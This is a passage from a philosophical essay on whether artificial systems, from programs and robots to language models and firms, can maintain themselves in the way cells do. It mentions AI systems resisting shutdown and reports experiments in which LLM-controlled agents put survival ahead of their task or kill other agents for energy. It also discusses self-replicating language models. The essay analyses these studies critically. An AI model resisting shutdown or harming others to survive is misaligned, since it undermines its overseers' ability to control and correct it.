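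Rosen's three equations also have a simple solution. A programmer can write three functions in which f always returns B, Φ always returns f, and B always returns Φ. Then f(A) is B, Φ(B) is f and B(f) is Φ, as the equations require, and each step finishes immediately. The circularity of the equations alone therefore doesn't make them impossible to compute. This program is not an organism, since each function only returns another that the programmer has already written. A defender of Rosen can say that the equations leave out something essential to closure, but would then need to show that the missing part makes closure impossible to compute.

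### The dispute over the proof

Other critics have argued that the proof itself is flawed, including Landauer and Bellman in 2002 and Chu and Ho in a series of papers from 2006. Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied that Chu and Ho had changed Rosen's definitions, and Chemero, Turvey and Kercel also defended the reasoning behind the proof. The result matters for artificial life because Letelier and colleagues argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a subset of the systems Rosen described. If they and Rosen were both right, the 1974 model and its successors would not properly simulate autopoiesis.

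Rubin and colleagues consider the attempts to refute Rosen inconclusive. They answer the attempt based on lambda calculus with the halting problem, the result that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. In their view, the closure that Mossio and colleagues describe is not computable if a computation has to finish. They add that checking whether an arbitrary system achieves closure in finite time amounts to deciding whether a program halts.

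This is a weak reply. The halting problem rules out a test that works for every program, but it is often easy to show that a particular program stops, as with the three short functions above. A computer can also simulate an endless process for as long as anyone wants, and Rubin and colleagues themselves describe life as a process that does not halt. Rubin and colleagues also object that Mossio and colleagues' equations do not accurately represent Rosen's scheme. If they are right, this objection is more serious and would apply to the three short functions too. They describe their conclusions as provisional.

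Rubin and colleagues also argue that protein folding is not algorithmic. In their view, a cell cannot maintain itself without folded enzymes, and enzymes cannot fold into their working shapes outside a cell. They add that the AI program AlphaFold predicts protein shapes only approximately and had to learn from structures that scientists had measured in the laboratory. But many enzymes can refold correctly in a test tube, and mutual dependence would not make folding impossible to compute. Fox and rabbit populations, for example, depend on each other, and ecologists calculate both with simple equations. AlphaFold's need for examples does not show what other programs could do.

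Their distinction between three claims is more useful:

- No algorithm can generate the behaviour of a living system.
- No finite set of axioms can describe a living system completely.
- A computer may predict what a living system does without explaining its autonomy or why anything has meaning for it.

They attribute the first two claims to Rosen and the third mainly to Maturana, Varela and later enactive theorists. The third could be true even if a computer simulated a bacterium perfectly. Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" in a sense close to this third claim. They allow for simulation and deny only that an algorithmic description fully accounts for how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. The self-maintenance condition does not need the first two claims, because under it a simulated bacterium lacks intrinsic goals if the simulation does not maintain itself.

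### Hardware and software

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases a different argument on how computers work. He objects that engineers separate software from hardware as completely as possible so that one machine can run any program. As a result, what happens in the software has almost nothing to do with the physical upkeep of the machine. He does not require an algorithm to halt, and he accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis, although he thinks such imitations will probably always be incomplete.

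According to Jaeger, a cell has no such separation. Its genes carry the information for making enzymes, some of which read and copy the genes, as if the tape of a Turing machine helped to build the head that reads it. Jaeger adds that the genes do not specify everything, because proteins fold under conditions that the whole cell maintains. A robot running a program would still differ from a cell, since people would have to supply its sensors, its motors and the rules that connect them to the software.

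*How biological codes break causal chains to enable autonomy for organisms* (2023) holds that closure to efficient causation requires the information inside a system to be isolated from the cycle of causes it informs, which casts doubt on the idea that organisms lack this separation. John von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, for example, needs a separate template. In a cell, the genetic code provides the isolation by translating from the domain of genes to that of proteins. Similarly, López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) use an extension of Rosen's model that is closed to efficient causation but open to formal causation, the kind of cause that information provides.

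Some separation between information and machinery may therefore help a system produce itself. But Jaeger is right that a cell makes the machinery that reads its genes, while a program does not make the computer that runs it. The important difference is whether the system produces its hardware, which it could do even if its hardware and software were separate.

Jaeger says that to close this gap, a program would have to generate its own hardware according to its intrinsic goals, which would require a new kind of computing and much more adaptable materials. He expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. The demand for new materials is reasonable, but the demand for intrinsic goals makes the argument circular. Jaeger explains intrinsic goals by an organism's ability to make itself, so he cannot also require a machine to have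 intrinsic goals before it counts as making itself.

### No program alone, or no artificial system

The arguments rule out different things:

| Argument | What it proves if sound | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Boden's, from metabolism | No purely virtual creature is alive | Artificial organisms with a chemistry of their own |
| Rosen's, from closure | No computation has an organism's closure, and no system with a complete computable model is closed | Artificial systems without such a model |
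| Jaeger's, from hardware and software | A program on an ordinary computer does not make itself | Systems that make their own hardware |
| Rubin and colleagues', from the causes of closure | Running an algorithm is not enough for closure, and present AI systems do not have it | Chemical systems that scientists build |

Boden and Jaeger give good reason to think that no program alone can maintain itself. This follows from what a program is and does not require Rosen's proof. Rubin and colleagues apply the same point to recent language models that use tools, keep memories and respond to feedback, because only information circulates in the loops these processes form.

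None of this rules out an artificial system that maintains itself. Imagine an automated factory that mines ore, makes its own chips, motors and robot arms, and replaces each part before it fails. The ordinary program that controls the factory does not maintain itself, but the factory as a whole produces all its parts, including the chips that run the program, so it seems to meet the definition of closure of constraints. It might also be possible to simulate the factory completely. If Rosen was right, a factory that can be completely simulated cannot be closed to efficient causation, so his defenders would have to identify a cause that the factory does not produce.

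They might choose the program, since engineers wrote it. But the factory copies the program onto every new chip, much as a cell copies DNA it did not design. The program's origin may affect whose goals the factory has, but that is separate from whether the factory now maintains itself.

Theorists who reject strong A-Life generally accept that people could make a self-maintaining system out of chemicals. Rubin and colleagues see promise in work on simple artificial cells. Maturana and Varela also thought people could design and make a living system, and suggested that someone might already have done so without realizing it. Zeleny described the scientist's task as setting up the conditions in which such a system would form itself.

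## Artificial systems that partly maintain or reproduce themselves

Some robots recharge themselves when their batteries run low, and some small language models can produce offspring that reproduce in turn, but nobody has built a factory that makes and replaces all its own parts. Whether such systems come close to meeting the self-maintenance condition depends partly on what counts as self-preservation.

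### Protecting oneself and producing oneself

A delivery robot keeps away from stairs because a broken robot cannot deliver parcels. This is instrumental self-maintenance, in which a system preserves itself as a means to a task. In constitutive self-maintenance, a system produces its own parts, as when a cell makes its enzymes and membrane.

The difference shows when survival no longer serves the task. If the robot avoids damage only to carry out its orders, and the company orders it to stop a runaway trolley with its own body, it will roll into the trolley's path. A cell has no orders, and it repairs its membrane whether or not it is useful to anyone. Both kinds of self-maintenance can occur in one system. A novelist may look after her health to finish a book, while her cells rebuild themselves regardless of the book. The bacterium that swims at random produces its own parts but does nothing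 to protect itself.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) mentions observations of AI systems that resist being shut down. Self-maintenance requires only that a system's activity help to keep it going, so a model that prevented its own shutdown might meet this condition for a while. The model would still not meet the closure condition, because it would produce none of the chips, power or weights it depends on. And if it resisted because it had a task to finish, the resistance would result from a goal it already had, so it could not explain how the model came to have one.

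### Robots and learners with internal needs

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose giving machines needs of their own. They object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out whose goals they are. Their proposed machines would aim above all to preserve themselves and would regulate their own bodily states, as an animal keeps its temperature within limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes this as building a robot that can sense danger to its own existence and would have to develop feelings to guide it. Man and Damasio draw on soft robotics and cite work on electronic skins that detect damage and materials that heal themselves.

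They propose a design and do not claim to have built such a robot. A skin that detected damage would give a robot something to regulate besides its assigned task, but a manufacturer would still make the skin, and a designer would still have programmed the robot to keep it whole. A self-healing material comes closer to self-repair, but it would heal just as well if removed from the robot, so the repair would not depend on the robot's activity.

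Di Paolo, who proposed adaptivity, tried regulating something deeper inside the machine, the activity of its artificial nerve cells. He developed his simulated robots in the early 2000s and returned to them in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010). The nerve cells steer each robot towards lights, and a cell's connections change only when its activity leaves a certain range. If the experimenter swaps the robot's left and right eyes, it turns away from the lights at first. The activity of some nerve cells then leaves its range, their connections change, and in successful runs the robot approaches the lights again.

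The robot recovers although it has no rule for swapped eyes. This plasticity comes from regulating an internal condition. But the robot seeks lights because the artificial evolution that produced it favoured robots that did so. A simulated nerve cell also doesn't decay when its activity leaves the range, so its survival doesn't depend on staying within it.

More recent learning agents get their reward from the state of a simulated body. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, describe the basic method, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2014. The agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its internal state is from a preferred state, and it earns a reward for reducing that distance:

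reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the preferred energy level is 10 and a piece of food adds 3. An agent with 4 units goes up to 7, which reduces its distance from the preferred level from 6 to 3, so its reward is 3. An agent with 9 units goes up to 12, which increases the distance from 1 to 2, so its reward is −1. The food's value therefore depends on the agent's condition, as it does for an animal.

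This partly answers the objection that a game-playing program would learn to lose as readily as to win if an engineer reversed the sign of its reward. With the sign reversed, this agent would run its energy down. If the program ended the run at zero energy, the agent would soon stop, much as a bacterium that swam away from sugar would starve. But the engineer also chose the preferred level and wrote the rule that ends the run. If she deleted that rule, the agent could run at zero energy forever, whereas no rule change would let a bacterium survive without energy.

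Agents of this kind differ in what happens when they fail to meet their needs. Chen and Chen describe a robot, Reachy, with internal variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity. It makes up two-syllable words and learns which ones get a caregiver to meet its needs, but low variables don't reduce what it can do. In a 2025 system by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, two agents express their energy levels to each other and share energy, and the run ends if the energy fails.

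### An agent with a limited life

Chen and Chen made the consequences of failure permanent. Their agent starts with 350 units of health, which can only fall, and it dies when they run out. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in polite or businesslike language. The agent chooses among four actions: refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. A separate program turns the choice into fixed text, so the agent isn't a language model of the usual kind. Unless the agent refuses silently, the partner then decides whether to protect it from ageing during that round.

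A healthy agent loses about 4 units a round to ageing and another 1.75 if it answers. If p is the chance that the partner protects the agent, an agent that answers loses 1.75 + 4(1 − p) units on average, whereas one that stays silent loses 4. Answering is therefore better than silence only if p is above about 44 per cent. The same events do more damage as health falls, up to nearly twice as much near death. The agent estimates p from its past encounters and favours the action with the longest expected remaining life.

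Agents learned which answers their partners tended to reward, and those that grew up among partners with the opposite habits learned the opposite. Health also affected their choices slightly, shifting about 5 percentage points of probability from some actions to others between agents with 50 rounds of expected life left and agents with one.

Chen and Chen then continued the lives of two groups of 200 adult agents under three sets of rules. Under the first, damage built up until the agent died. Under the second, the program restored the agent's health after every round, and under the third, its health never changed. Agents under the second and third sets of rules worked for an external score instead of a longer life. Under all three, giving the kind of answer that partners favoured raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points, but only the mortal agents carried the benefit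 into the next round. Over 40 rounds, mortal agents that used what they had learned about styles and partners lived about one round longer than those that ignored it.

Some of this follows from the design, since a benefit to health cannot last if the program restores health after each round. But the experiment does show that the same social learning can serve either a score or the agent's own future. It is less clear that this future belongs to the agent in the way a bacterium's future belongs to the bacterium, because death is irreversible only within a run. The experimenters saved each adult and started several runs from the copy, so an agent that died in one run could still be alive in another.

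Chen and Chen say that self-production and organizational closure would be a stronger achievement than their own. Precariousness, in their sense, requires that an agent's condition can deteriorate, that its actions affect this, and that the changes affect what it does later. An enactive theorist would also require that the parts that produce the agent's behavior can themselves deteriorate. Their agent's health is a number in memory, and the program that chooses its actions works equally well whether that number is 350 or 5.

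### Language models that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami used language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to control agents on a simulated grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. It died if it ran out of energy. The instructions explained these rules and listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but did not tell the agents to survive.

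In one experiment, the instructions told each agent to collect a treasure. Agents controlled by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both routes.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival ahead of the task. But an agent must survive to collect the treasure, so it might turn back for the sake of the task. The models that always complied made only about half as much progress on the poisoned route as on the safe one, which suggests that their agents died before reaching the treasure. A better test would let the agent finish the task but kill it immediately afterwards.

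Another experiment placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials. When the experimenters added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy. The percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials.

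Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's behaviour without the added sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct. Their other explanation, that models learn patterns of survival reasoning from human writing, fits the result at least as well. A model that continues a story about starvation may describe a desperate character, and a sentence that turns the story into a game may change the character. The resulting behaviour could look like self-preservation even if it neither served a task nor helped keep the model in existence. When an agent dies, the simulation removes it from the grid, but the language model that chose its moves is unharmed and can go on controlling other agents.

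### Organization that ends with the task

Self-maintenance might also occur among a system's ideas. Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, look for it using RAF networks, a formal version of autocatalytic sets. In chemistry, a set of reactions is a RAF if each reaction has a catalyst that the set produces or that comes from the food supply, and if the set can make everything it uses from that food (*The Universe Learning Itself*, 2025). In Vieira and Gabora's extension to thinking, a stimulus or an existing idea "catalyses" a mental operation that produces a new idea, which may in turn catalyse other operations.

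They find that AI systems have limited, task-specific forms of this organization but lack closure that persists from one context to another. They suggest that these short-lived networks may explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. For instance, a user might give a model a few sentences in an invented language with translations. The model may use one sentence to interpret another, and then use both to translate a third. In a new conversation without the examples, it has to start again.

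*Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood* (2024) used the same framework but took a stricter view, that current AI systems are not autocatalytic at all. It also describes a network that lasts only while the stimulus is present, which is close to what Vieira and Gabora now attribute to AI systems.

Even a lasting RAF could lack closure of constraints, because its catalysts may all come from outside. A model's fixed weights and the user's prompt would also come from outside in this way. A network of ideas that kept rebuilding itself from one conversation to the next would resemble Barandiaran and Rama's web of habits more than a cell. Barandiaran and Rama might say it had goals if it could also fall apart.

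### Language models with offspring

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether language models can reproduce and evolve. Most of the experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, that learn little besides a short program called a genome. This program trains a new model to repeat the genome. A fixed environment, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the program and samples text from the new model, and that text becomes the next generation's genome.

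Hintze followed one line of models for three generations and took 20 offspring genomes from each model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, because almost any change to such a compact program breaks it. When Hintze added comments that the program ignores, some errors in the comments were harmless and later generations inherited them. In another experiment, 100 poor copiers competed for computing time. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent.

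A larger model is much harder to reproduce by teaching, because a short genome cannot contain everything the model has learned. Hintze tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model with 0.6 billion weights. A new model with the same design learned from two billion tokens, or pieces of text, that the parent had produced. The child copied the genome almost perfectly, but on a set of benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance. For example, if the parent scored 55 per cent on a test where guessing would score 25, the child would score about 35. Hintze judges that copying large models by teaching is not yet technically or economically feasible. A model could easily copy its weights exactly, but its descendants could not evolve without variation.

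### Why offspring are not enough

Hintze argues that these models can meet a Darwinian definition of life although they depend on the box. No organism reproduces without relying on its surroundings, and a virus needs the machinery of a host cell. Hintze compares the box to that host and to the physics and chemistry around a cell.

The comparison with a host is better, because people have to maintain the box, just as they maintain the computer that runs Tierra's strings of code. If the box broke, no model in the line would repair it. In Rosen's terms, the models are not closed to efficient causation, because some of the efficient causes come from outside.

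The genome and the model help to produce each other. The genome directs the training that creates the model, and the model's weights determine which genome the box is likely to sample next. On a generous reading of closure of constraints, the two might form a small closed set, like the pair of catalysts in a flask. But each step produces a new file without maintaining the old one. If a faulty disk damages a model's weights, producing a new file will not restore them.

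A defender could treat the whole line of models as one organization, as Saborido and colleagues treated parents and offspring in their account of ovaries. But a salmon's body builds the ovaries that produce the next generation, while the models rely on the same outside machinery in every generation. Reproduction also isn't necessary for self-maintenance, since mules are usually sterile but maintain themselves as well as horses do.

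### A firm and its models

Hintze thinks language models come close to meeting the autopoietic definition of life, because they already write code and training data for other language models. In Hintze's study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the box and the first genome, although Hintze prompted it and reviewed its code. If models help make other models, the self-maintaining system might be larger than any single model.

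Suppose a laboratory's models write most of its code and earn the money that pays for its chips. Some of the dependence within the laboratory is then circular, because each model writes code that helps train the next, which in turn improves the code for the one after that. But this loop depends on processors that neither the models nor the code produce, so it has the same gap as Hintze's lines of models. If the system also includes the laboratory's staff, bank account and data centres, it contains people who can replace a broken processor.

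When the firm replaces a chip in its laboratory, it uses one it has bought. An animal also takes in what it needs, but it digests food and builds its own tissue, whereas the chip arrives ready for use. One could count the chip manufacturers as part of the system, but they need mines, power stations and machine-tool makers, all of which need farms to feed their workers. A system that produced everything it needed would include much of the economy, and the laboratory would be only a small part of it.

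Buying some parts does not by itself prevent closure, because a closed set of constraints may depend on others outside it, as the body's organs may depend on a winter coat. But the firm would still need constraints that maintain one another directly, and revenue is too indirect to complete such a set, as it was for the vending machine. Mossio and Bich consider whether systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses, could realize closure. A firm has something like regulatory control, because its managers cut costs or change prices when income falls. This gives it a better claim than a hurricane, but whether it is closed depends heavily on how one describes it.

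If the firm is organizationally closed, the self-maintenance condition allows it to have goals of its own, and on Mossio and Bich's account its goal would be to keep existing. The model would be more like an organ. It would meet Mossio and colleagues' three requirements for having a function, because it helps maintain the firm, the firm produces it, and other parts of the firm contribute in different ways. But having a function is not the same as having a goal. The firm might even stay in business by deleting the model and replacing it with a cheaper one, as a cell replaces a worn enzyme.

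The firm's employees are also parts of the firm, but unlike the model, they are self-maintaining organisms and so have goals of their own. If models also decided what to buy and whom to hire, they would regulate the firm much as a nervous system regulates a body. The self-maintenance condition attributes a thirsty animal's goal of finding water to the whole animal, because its nervous system cannot survive alone. By the same reasoning, the goals would belong to the firm even if its models made every decision.
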